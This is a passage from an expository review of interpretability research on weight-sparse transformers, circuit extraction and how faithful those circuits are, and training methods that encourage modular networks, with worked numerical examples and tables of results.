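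On ordinary code outside the task, the channel that receives the copied quote type is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this example because it was unusually clear, and not every node in the circuit has a single meaning. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the explanation covers only the nine that matter for this task.

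### A bracket counter that predicts its own mistakes

The bracket-counting task is harder. The model has to end a flat list with one closing bracket and a nested list with two, so it needs to know how deeply nested the current position is. According to Gao and colleagues, the model does this in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates three residual channels, which an attention head in the second layer combines into a single bracket detector.
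2. The head's query is close to zero, so it attends equally to every token. Its output is the average of the detector over all the text so far, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in the fourth layer turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. If the average is high enough, the head signals that the list is nested, and the model predicts two closing brackets.

But unlike a count, an average depends on how much text there is. It also includes any opening brackets before the list. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. In this example, the detector is 1 on opening brackets and 0 on other tokens, and the model predicts two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15.

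| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Correct ending | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | One | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Two | One |

The researchers tested both predicted mistakes. When they put a comment containing an unmatched opening bracket before a flat list, the model ended the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, the model ended it with only one bracket, and its accuracy fell along with the averaged signal. The long-list failure also occurred in the unpruned model.

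These predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size because the researchers extracted the circuit using ordinary examples, then used it to find unfamiliar inputs on which the whole model fails. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness isn't unique to sparse training. This doesn't show that dense models also average a bracket detector, since other methods of counting could fail on long lists too.

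The explanation is less complete than the one for quotation marks. To get such a simple circuit, the researchers removed some components by hand and rescaled two others to compensate. For example, a third-layer attention block seemed mainly to amplify the averaged signal. Removing the block raised the loss by 0.004, while replacing its contribution with a multiple of the second layer's output raised it by 0.0007. The researchers warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition, although they think the removed parts were harmless duplicates in this case.

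### How much of the network the circuits explain

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the variable appears again, another head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from there. Gao and colleagues call this a partial explanation.

For each circuit, the researchers also counted all the connections between the parts they had described and the rest of the network. If a circuit has few such connections, someone might be able to find it by following connections, without first knowing which task to study.

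| Circuit | Connections to the rest of the network | Could someone trace it without task examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation marks | 41 | The researchers are optimistic |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description | Probably difficult |

The bracket and variable circuits come from OpenAI's sparse model (Gao et al. 2025), which has about 0.4 billion weights, most of them zero. Because the model is publicly available, other researchers have been able to study the weights that no known circuit accounts for.

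In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set nonzero MLP weights to zero one at a time and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model then proposed up to 100 rules for when it matters. In one sparse model trained on simple stories, one weight mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

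To score a rule, the researchers restored the removed weight only where the rule applied and measured what fraction of the increase in loss this undid. They then did the same only where the rule did not apply. The score was the smaller of the first fraction and one minus the second. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.001, that undoes 90% of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else undoes only 10%, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens, which excluded rules that always applied.

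| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and were trained on the same text. Sparse training raised the share of reliably explained weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter were reliably explained. Individual weights had smaller effects in the dense models, as one would expect if each computation is spread over many weights, and smaller effects are harder to measure.

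Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed the test. And a rule that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Understanding a whole sparse model would therefore take much more than the circuits found so far.

### Mixed concepts and limited scale

Sparse training reduced the mixing of concepts but did not eliminate it. In the more complicated circuits, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition across small groups of nodes may be efficient, in which case it would remain in larger models. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with the millions of dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders often have. Much wider models might then separate the remaining concepts.

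Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate. The bracket signal, for example, has different levels for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Someone who knows only when this node is active would miss the information the circuit needs.

To measure how common this is, the researchers replaced each node in a circuit with a two-valued switch. Many circuits still worked. The results were noisy, but circuits from wider models generally worked better after the replacement. At a fixed total model size, circuits from models with more nonzero weights also worked better, even though they were larger, so the sparsest model is not the easiest to interpret by every measure.

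Freezing removed nodes at their averages is a weaker test of a circuit than replacing them with varied values from real inputs. The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* disputes how well the extracted circuits match the full models.

Scale is the most obvious limit. Gao and colleagues could not preserve the gains in legibility beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. More capable models may also perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even if they don't, a complete circuit for a complicated behaviour would be enormous, and people would probably need automated tools to understand it.

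Gao and colleagues do not expect to train the most capable models this way. They eventually aim to build one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They hope to find patterns in its circuits to look for in larger, dense models.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

That plan depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. They tend to have high losses on the same tokens, but this is weak evidence of similar internal workings, because much of the difficulty of predicting a token comes from the text itself. Across individual tokens, the losses of a sparse and a dense model had a correlation of 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models with different random starting weights.

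Gao and colleagues tried to create a closer correspondence by training a sparse model to imitate an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP step, they added a bridge, which translates activations between the two models. One half of the bridge converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's channels, and the other half converts it back. Training combines three goals:

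- The sparse model should predict the next token well.
- Each half of a bridge should accurately reproduce the other model's activations.
- A computation that starts in one model and finishes in the other should give the same output as the dense model.

The last goal matters because a bridge could translate activations accurately overall and still lose details that later layers need. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP steps, so there are 256 ways to divide them between the two models. The researchers trained only on runs that switched models once, which takes much less compute but does not guarantee that other combinations work.

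They then tested whether a concept found in the sparse model could control the dense one. They chose a channel by hand from a sparse circuit and measured how its activation differed between two versions of a prompt. They used the bridge to turn this difference into a change in the dense model's activations, and could apply that change at any strength from zero to full.

In the first test, the channel represented the type of quotation mark. The researchers gave the dense model a string that began with a double mark and shifted the model's activations toward those for a single mark. The probability that the model would close the string with a single mark rose steeply.

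In the second test, the channel was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. The prompt ended with "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Shifting the activations toward those for "while True" made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the quotation test.

Both tests suggest that the bridge found directions that the dense model uses, but they don't show that the dense model computes these features in the same steps as the sparse one. The tasks were simple, and the dense model had only four layers. A simpler method might work just as well, such as shifting the dense model's activations by their average difference between the two kinds of prompt.

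The researchers propose training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which should require fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does. They have not yet demonstrated this.

### Making an existing model's weights sparse

A later method, from *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), avoids training a second model. It approximates a dense weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zero. This creates a row of intermediate units between W's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B, and researchers can remove one without changing what the others contribute.

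An approximation with a limited number of nonzero entries can't be equally accurate for every possible input, so the method runs sample text through the original model and prioritizes accuracy on the kinds of activation that occur. It matched the accuracy of competing methods, which train replacements for parts of a model, with less than 1% of the data they used. Its circuits also generally needed fewer connections to perform the test tasks.

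Yan and colleagues applied the method to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix in it. Replacing many matrices at once lets small errors build up. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices and then adjusted the nonzero entries to restore performance. The method takes less compute to get sparse circuits from a dense model, but having few connections doesn't guarantee that the intermediate units correspond to concepts people recognize.

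## Do small circuits show what a sparse model really computes?

The pruning search looks for a small circuit that gives correct answers. It doesn't check whether the circuit's parts do the same thing inside the full model, so it could find one that solves a task by a method the model never uses. In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, reported signs of this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

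### A replication on simple stories

Drori trained one dense and three sparse transformers, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. The densest of the sparse models had one nonzero weight in 64, and the sparsest had one in 500. The replication used three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should predict "he".
- **Two names.** After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", it should predict "him", the pronoun for the first name.
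- **Questions.** The model should end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop, as appropriate.

The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. On the pronoun and two-name tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the question task, only two did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. In one circuit for the two-name task, an attention head attends most strongly to the start of the prompt, which lets it pick up the gender of the first name and mostly ignore the second.

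The original pruning by Gao and colleagues froze removed nodes at their average activation. Drori instead set them to zero, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. The pronoun circuit, for example, needed about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with averages. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, so the tests below don't show directly that the circuits of Gao and colleagues have the same faults.

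### Four signs of unfaithful circuits

For the first test, Drori made the pronoun task meaningless by changing the correct next word to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still small, and a researcher who looked only at the circuit's size and accuracy might conclude that the model had learned this rule.

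The second sign was a missing attention pattern. One pronoun circuit used a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning had removed everything that computes where this head attends, so in the circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the head's values were large on names and close to zero elsewhere. If a prompt has seven tokens and the value is 7 on the name and 0 on the others, the average is 1, which is enough to pass on the gender. The explanation therefore omits the important step of how the full model finds the name.

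Some nodes also changed roles:

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Early node in a two-name circuit | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output in a two-name circuit | Final activation depends on the first name's gender | Final activation does not depend on the first name |
| MLP output in a question circuit | Separates questions from other sentences | Does not separate them |

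The first case is the mildest. If the node is near zero for the other gender in both versions, it still separates male from female names, but with a shifted baseline. In the other two cases, the node cannot have the same function in the full model as it has in the circuit.

The last test used unfamiliar prompts. Drori pruned on two-name prompts in which the names always had opposite genders. Two rules fit such prompts equally well, but they disagree when the genders match:

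| Names in order | Correct pronoun | Rule A: match the first name | Rule B: choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita, Alex (male) | her | her | her |
| Leo, Alex (male) | him | him | her |
| Rita, Mia | her | her | him |

The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must have relied mainly on something like rule A. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as rule B would. Parts of the full model may follow rule B while other parts override them. Pruning would then have found a real part of the model, but one that is misleading about what the whole model does.

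### How removing parts can create a circuit

One explanation is that removed parts can cancel each other out. Suppose three parts of a network add 1, 4 and −4 to the score for the right answer, and the network answers correctly if the total is positive.

| Parts left in place | Total score |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Only the part that adds 1 | 1 |
| The parts that add 1 and 4 | 5 |
| The parts that add 1 and −4 | −3 |

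Removing both large parts leaves the score unchanged, so they look irrelevant, even though removing just one changes the score a lot. The search can also remove only the part that subtracts 4, which makes the circuit better at the task than the full network. With 20 removable parts, there are more than a million combinations, and the search looks for one that gives the desired answer. Freezing parts at their averages doesn't prevent this, because the search still chooses which parts to freeze.

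Normalization, the final rescaling of the residual stream that contributes to self-repair, can also make a circuit look better than it is. Suppose the full model's stream has a component of 1 toward the right answer and 10 in unrelated directions. Its length is about 10.05, so dividing by the length leaves about 0.1 toward the answer. If a circuit's stream has only 0.3 toward the answer and 0.4 in unrelated directions, its length is 0.5, and the same division gives 0.6. The circuit's final signal is about six times as strong as the full model's even though it lost 70% of the useful component.

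To stop this, Drori ran the full model first and used its scaling factors in the circuit. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On the two-name task, fixed scaling improved performance on same-gender prompts for circuits from a model with 3,072 residual channels, but worsened it for circuits from a model with 1,024. Drori considers fixed scaling right in principle but not a full solution, and warns that the difference between the models may partly reflect lucky or unlucky pruning settings.

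Another common check is to remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model in place. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls a circuit complete if this does as much damage as removing the whole model. Gao and colleagues ran a similar check, and performance collapsed. The collapse shows that the full model needs the circuit's nodes for the task, but not that they do the same job when the circuit runs alone.

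The check can also reveal that a circuit is missing parts. Korznikov and colleagues tested 20-neuron circuits for 16 predictions in their model with eight active neurons per layer. In 14 cases, the circuit alone gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability. Removing the circuit cut the word's probability to a fifth or less of the original in only 11 cases. For some words, including "mirror" and "read", much of the probability remained because other neurons supported the same prediction.

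### Ablations chosen to break the circuit

In the comments on Drori's post, a researcher who had seen similar problems elsewhere proposed a stricter test, which removes random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, or lets an adversary choose the most damaging subset, instead of always removing all of them. In the three-part example, the adversary would remove only the part that adds 4, and the supposed one-part circuit would fail. The search could no longer rely on cancellation, so there would also be no need to fix the scaling factors.

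In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a dense 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 active pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They used three methods to search for the pieces responsible for this prediction, then let an adversary choose how strongly to ablate each of the other pieces.

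| Ablations used in the search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only those pieces | Probability under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything else | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | Not reported | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit looks excellent by the usual standard. It is tiny, makes the right prediction more confidently than the full model, and also works for "The lady lost". Its pieces correspond almost exactly to the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit. One carries the gender of "princess" forward, and the other detects that a pronoun is likely after "lost". But the six pieces don't suppress pathways that favour other words, which the full model has to do. Even the 150-piece circuit doesn't capture everything, and random ablation alone was not enough to expose the missing pieces.

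An adversarial test can be too strict, however. The adversary may combine tiny amounts of noise from many unused parts until they change the answer, which would make even a good explanation fail. The commenter suggested making the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts so that it can't exploit the noise in each one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to demand, but they suggest considering which ablations people would realistically want to perform when they study or edit a model.

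No published study appears to have used adversarial pruning to repeat the comparison between sparse and dense models. Circuits would probably be larger in both, so the 16-fold difference could shrink, disappear or increase. Drori stresses that the replication shows a problem with the pruning method and provides little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising.

### Testing one weight at a time

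Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested sparse training without extracting circuits. In their July 2026 study, described in the previous section, they scored rules for when single weights matter in two sparse and two dense transformers, including one of each from Drori's replication. They scored the rules on text from the full range of each model's training data, or a close substitute, instead of text from a single task.

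A rule that selected tokens at random would score about as much as the share of tokens it covered. The study limits rules to half of all tokens, so random rules would score at most about 0.5, well below the 0.75 needed to pass. But picking the best of 100 rules can still reward a lucky fit to one sample of text. The researchers therefore scored the winning rules on new text, then repeated this on ten separate samples and kept only weights that passed reliably. For Drori's two models, the results were:

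| Test | Sparse model | Dense model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text used to write the rules | 21.4% | 13.2% | 8.2 points | 1.6 |
| New text | 17% | 9% | 8 points | 1.9 |
| Reliable across ten samples of new text | 9.6% | 1.5% | 8.1 points | 6.4 |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim are right that the gap widens as the test becomes stricter if the gap is measured as the ratio of the sparse model's pass rate to the dense model's, but the difference in percentage points barely changes. The stricter test eliminated more than half of the sparse model's apparent successes and almost nine-tenths of the dense model's. On new text, OpenAI's sparse model had a pass rate of 35%, compared with 5% for Pythia-70m, the other dense model.

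Scores in the sparse models also depended less on the choice of text. About 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across the ten samples, compared with 47% in Pythia. Changing the language model that wrote the rules could shift the share of interpretable weights by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the four models' ranking, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single percentage.

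This answers part of the objection. Only one weight changes at a time, so a search can't combine removals that happen to work well together or discard most of the stream to exploit normalization. The sparse models' advantage must come from something else, probably sparse training.

The study also found some support for one of the original circuits. A weight in the quotation-mark circuit makes the full model less likely to close a string too early. A rule based only on the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, because that token doesn't show whether a string is open. A rule that also used the eight previous tokens scored 0.83. This suggests that at least this part of the circuit has a recognizable and relevant role across ordinary code.

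An extracted circuit can be unfaithful even if its weights are interpretable, because pruning can combine them into a computation that the full model doesn't perform. Each rule also covers only one weight, and most refer to a single token. For example, one neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech. Some input weights that respond to "said" or "whispered" raise its activation, while some that respond to "thought" or "believed" lower it. Understanding the neuron requires knowing how these weights work together, which the score for each weight doesn't measure.

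### When researchers optimize for small circuits

Drori concludes that researchers should not aim only for smaller circuits with lower loss, because this can favour misleading explanations. In the replication, for example, Drori chose early on to set removed nodes to zero because this improved the trade-off between circuit size and loss, and only later suspected that it had made the circuits less faithful.

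The problem predates weight-sparse language models. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) replaced activity outside published circuits with activity from other inputs and looked for the prompts on which the circuits did worst. The circuit for GPT-2's name-copying task, described earlier, failed to match the full model on some ordinary prompts from that task.

The number of connections in a circuit can also fall without any simplification. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied image transformers after removing 70% or 90% of their weights. Their circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but removing that many weights at random would alone make the circuits about 3.3 and 10 times smaller. As a share of the remaining weights, the circuits were no smaller. In one of the 90%-sparse models, they took up a larger share than in the dense model when the researchers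 replaced ablated activations with averages, but the difference was no longer clear when they used activations from other images. These models were made sparse only after ordinary training, so the result doesn't carry over directly to models trained to be sparse.

A direct measure of faithfulness would help, but it is hard to define. Drori tried ranking nodes by how much removing them hurt the full model, then checking how many of the top 20 appeared in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they only keep activations within their normal range. A good explanation of the task might reasonably leave them out.

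Until there is a better measure, the most convincing evidence comes from tests that the search could not optimize for, such as new kinds of input and different ablations. The bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted that the full model would fail on very long lists. By contrast, many of Drori's two-name circuits wrongly predicted that the full model would fail on same-gender prompts, which it usually got right.

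## Can training sort a network into separate modules?

Finding faithful circuits would be easier if a network consisted of separate parts that researchers could study one at a time. Among 100 neurons, 4,950 pairs could interact, but only 1,200 could if the neurons were split into four groups of 25 with no links between groups. A researcher interested in one behaviour could also ignore the groups that don't contribute to it.

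Separately wired modules only make a network easier to interpret if they also do different jobs. Clustering scores, like those that dropout raised on MNIST, don't show whether they do. The methods below try to produce modules during training, and they differ in how well the modules match recognizable subtasks.

### Charging for long connections

In an ordinary fully connected network, neurons have no location. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes neither the output nor an L1 or L2 penalty, so training has no reason to keep related neurons together. In brains, by contrast, longer connections use more energy and space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitated this by giving every neuron a position and charging for the length of its connections:

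total loss = task loss + λ × Σ (length × abs(weight))

length = A × sideways distance + gap between layers

The method is called brain-inspired modular training. If A is zero, all connections between layers have the same length and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty. With A = 2, layers one unit wide and a gap of 0.1 between them, a connection to the neuron directly above is penalized 0.1 per unit of weight, and a connection to a neuron half a layer's width to the side is penalized 1.1.

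Gradient descent alone can leave strongly connected neurons far apart, because it has to weaken a connection before it can move it. Every 200 steps, the procedure therefore takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with another neuron in its layer, choosing the swap that most reduces the total penalty. The neurons keep their weights when they move, so the network's output stays the same.

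Liu and colleagues tested this on small problems that a laptop could handle in two hours or less. In one, a network computed two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two parts, one for each formula, with no visible links between them. In another, three outputs were sums of the same squared inputs, and one layer ended up with exactly three active neurons, one for each square.

| Problem | Without the method | With the method |
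|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss 0.0058 | Loss 0.0074 |
| Formulas that share squares | Loss 0.000011 | Loss 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points | Loss 0.00012 | Loss 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.5% correct | 98.0% correct |

The loss rose about eightfold on the second problem and elevenfold on the third, and the network made a third more mistakes on MNIST. The losses remained small in absolute terms, and Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest.

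The addition network shows how modules can be separate without dividing up the work. It had three visible parts, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the parts to voters, but a majority vote should usually survive the loss of one voter. The parts may work more like the five frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, none of which clearly separated the candidate answers on its own. Studying one part alone would show how it scores answers, but not why the network gets them right.

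Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the method helps an automated search find circuits in an MNIST network. The search copied single activations from a run on one digit into a run on another, and kept the neurons that moved the output most toward the first digit's output. After training with the method, the output of the circuit for telling 8s from 3s differed from the full network's by 1.27 on average, compared with 2.34 after training with an L1 penalty alone. For telling 4s from 9s, the averages were 1.33 and 1.38, a gap well within the margin of error.

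The search was less than 2% faster, but the swaps increased training memory by about half and made training take much longer. Nainani describes the circuits as detectors of circles and straight lines, but any neurons that separate the two digits would pass this test. Nainani also warns that such sparse networks might have mostly polysemantic neurons, in which case finding a circuit would not make it readable.

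Results are more encouraging on this point for recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time. When *Growing Brains* applied the method to a recurrent network that learned a set of related tasks, neurons with similar functions also ended up close together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

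### A penalty derived from noise

Noise can also lead a network to keep unrelated information separate. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) used a network with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Each output was its own random function of just one input. The network could solve the task with four separate channels, but there are far more solutions that mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later.

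The researchers added noise to each neuron, with a variance proportional to its activation h raised to a power α. If one layer's noise has strength σ, it adds this much squared error to the next layer's inputs on average:

extra error = σ² × Σ w² × abs(h)^α

Here w is the neuron's outgoing weights. When α is 0, the noise is the same for every neuron and the formula is an L2 penalty, which produced no modules. When α is 1 (as in Poisson noise) or 2, more active neurons are noisier, and the network formed four groups. With α = 2, the formula has the same form as the dropout penalty derived earlier, and training with 5% dropout also produced modular wiring.

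Adding this sum to the loss in every layer, without any noise, had the same effect. Qian and colleagues call the sum the weighted-activity penalty. It works only in nonlinear networks. In a linear network with α = 2, mixing the inputs doesn't increase the penalty, just as the 45-degree rotation didn't change the dropout penalty.

When only one input is active at a time, the Poisson version in a linear network reduces to a product of L1 and squared L2 norms:

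penalty = Σ over hidden neurons of (sum of squared outgoing weights) × (sum of absolute incoming weights)

Like a plain L1 penalty, the second factor favours neurons that take a single input. The penalty is close to zero for a neuron with almost no outgoing weight, so there is less pressure to shut that neuron down completely. In a linear network with 32 hidden neurons that learned to copy four inputs, this penalty grouped the neurons by input, while plain L1 and L2 penalties did not. In a deeper network, this penalty also produced modules but left some neurons dead, a problem that the weighted-activity penalty avoided.

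The modules matched the task even when the task required some mixing. When the task combined two inputs before applying the curves, the network combined them in the first layer and then kept four separate channels. When the mixing came last, the channels stayed separate until the final layer.

Stronger noise made the modules clearer but raised the test loss. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear also grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output does not depend on a certain input, a network needs nearby examples in which that input varies, and it needs them for every input at once. If ten examples are enough to cover one input, eight inputs could require 100 million.

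### Penalizing paths instead of connections

A network with few connections can still link every input to every output. If four inputs feed one neuron that feeds four outputs, eight connections create sixteen paths. Four separate chains, each running from one input through its own neuron to one output, also use eight connections but create only four paths. If all the weights are equal, an L1 penalty is the same for both designs.

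Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, therefore penalize paths. If W is a matrix of all the connections in a recurrent network, its kth power gives the combined strength of all paths with k steps. They add these powers up to a fixed length:

R = αW + (αW)² + (αW)³ + …

The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in R that link an input to an output. Setting α to 0.8 makes longer paths count less. In the example above, the penalty for the shared neuron is four times the penalty for the separate chains.

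R adds positive and negative paths together before taking absolute values, so two strong paths that cancel add nothing to the penalty. This could make a network harder to read, because training can lower the penalty by adding a second path that offsets the first. The path-penalized networks did have larger weights than those trained with L1, even though their combined paths were weaker. The noise-based penalties can't be lowered this way.

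The networks had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 16 outputs, and their main task was to average four groups of noisy signals over five time steps. On this task and a variant with intermittent signals, the best path-penalized network had a lower test error than the best L1 network. However, the best L1 network used the weakest L1 penalty tested, so an even weaker one might have narrowed the gap. The path penalty doesn't require the hidden neurons to form groups, so it can clarify which inputs affect which outputs without giving a researcher separate parts to study.

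### Why sparse wiring may not separate functions

A more direct approach is to assign neurons to groups before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them. A simple version is:

total loss = task loss − λ × (squared weights inside groups / all squared weights)

Filan and colleagues found that training for clusterability made multilayer perceptrons more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. But in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) report that a penalty based on preassigned clusters reduces accuracy and doesn't reliably make those clusters more specialized than the ones in ordinary networks.

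In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) offer a likely reason. They connected two 100-neuron recurrent networks and gave each a different MNIST digit. The pair had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each network could specialize in its own digit and send the other only a single bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

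They varied the number of links between the halves and measured specialization in three ways. They retrained a small readout to see which digit each half could identify, located the weights needed to recognize each digit, and measured how closely each half's activity followed its own digit.

| Links in each direction | Share of possible links | Modularity score Q | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
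| 10,000 | 100% | 0 | Little or none |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.41 | Starting to rise clearly on one measure |
| 100 | 1% | 0.49 | Starting to rise on the other two |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | High on all three |

The highest possible Q for two equal groups is 0.5, so a network can score over 80% of the maximum while its halves still share most of their work. A hundred links can carry far more than the one bit the task requires, so a penalty that only makes links between groups rare may leave their functions entangled. Specialization did increase as links became scarcer, so the objection is only to moderate separation.

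Rossigneux and Haroun avoid relying on the wiring. They divide a layer of 512 neurons into 4, 8 or 16 groups and, for each image, switch off every group except the most active one. Their extra loss has two parts:

routing loss = average uncertainty about each image's group − uncertainty about the group across all images

Uncertainty here means entropy. With two groups, the best result is −0.69, which occurs when every image clearly belongs to one group and each group gets half the images. The result is 0 if every image goes to the same group or if every image is split evenly between both.

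On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Related classes shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance, and some groups responded mainly to dogs or vehicles, even though the method never used class labels to choose the groups. Knowing that a group responds mainly to dogs narrows down where to look in the network but doesn't explain how the group recognizes them.

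### Changing the strength and exponent of a penalty

Modules can also form without any groups, positions or routing. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five tasks at once. Given two seven-bit numbers, a and b, a network had to output the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The loss was:

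total loss = average task loss + l × Σ over weight matrices of the average of abs(w)^γ

The strength l and the exponent γ both affect which weights survive. With l = 1, and ignoring the averaging, the penalty pulls a positive weight toward zero with a force of γ × w^(γ − 1):

| Exponent γ | Pull at w = 1 | Pull at w = 0.01 | Pull at w = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
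| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

Suppose the task pushes a weight upward with a constant force of 0.05. With an exponent of 2, the weight shrinks until the two forces balance at 0.025. With an exponent of 1.5, they balance at about 0.001. With an exponent of 1, the penalty's pull is always stronger than the task's push, so the weight goes to zero. With any exponent above 1, as with the L2 penalty, the pull fades to nothing as the weight nears zero, so even a slight push from the task keeps the weight from reaching zero. This applies to individual weights, since an L2 penalty can still remove a whole ReLU neuron, as shown earlier.

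Shi and colleagues found the weights that mattered for a task by removing each weight separately and measuring the change in that task's output. They kept the weights with the largest effects, up to a quarter of each matrix, and set the rest to zero. They also scored how concentrated each important weight's effects were on one task. A weight that affects only one task scores 1, one that affects two tasks equally scores 0.375, and one that affects all five equally scores 0.

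In the third layer, the median score across 30 networks was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 at a strength of 1, 0.88 at 5 and 0.87 at 10. (These strengths are five times the l used in training.) The first layer remained much less specialized, perhaps because all the tasks can use the same early processing of the inputs. At a strength of 5, each task needed far fewer weights than without a penalty, and these weights alone performed nearly as well as the full network.

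At the same penalty strength, exponents of 0.5 and 1 gave small, specialized sets of weights. An exponent of 2 gave larger sets that performed worse alone and were less specialized in the deeper layers. But changing the exponent also changes the size of the penalty. For a weight of 0.01, the penalty is a hundred times smaller with an exponent of 2 than with an exponent of 1. Comparing networks with equal task performance would be fairer.

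The accuracy results also don't show how much the penalty lowers the full network's accuracy, because Shi and colleagues divide each extracted part's accuracy by the accuracy of the full network it came from. A part can score well by matching a full network that the penalty has made worse. On the a(a + b) task, the least accurate full network in one set of tests got only 78% of the output bits right.

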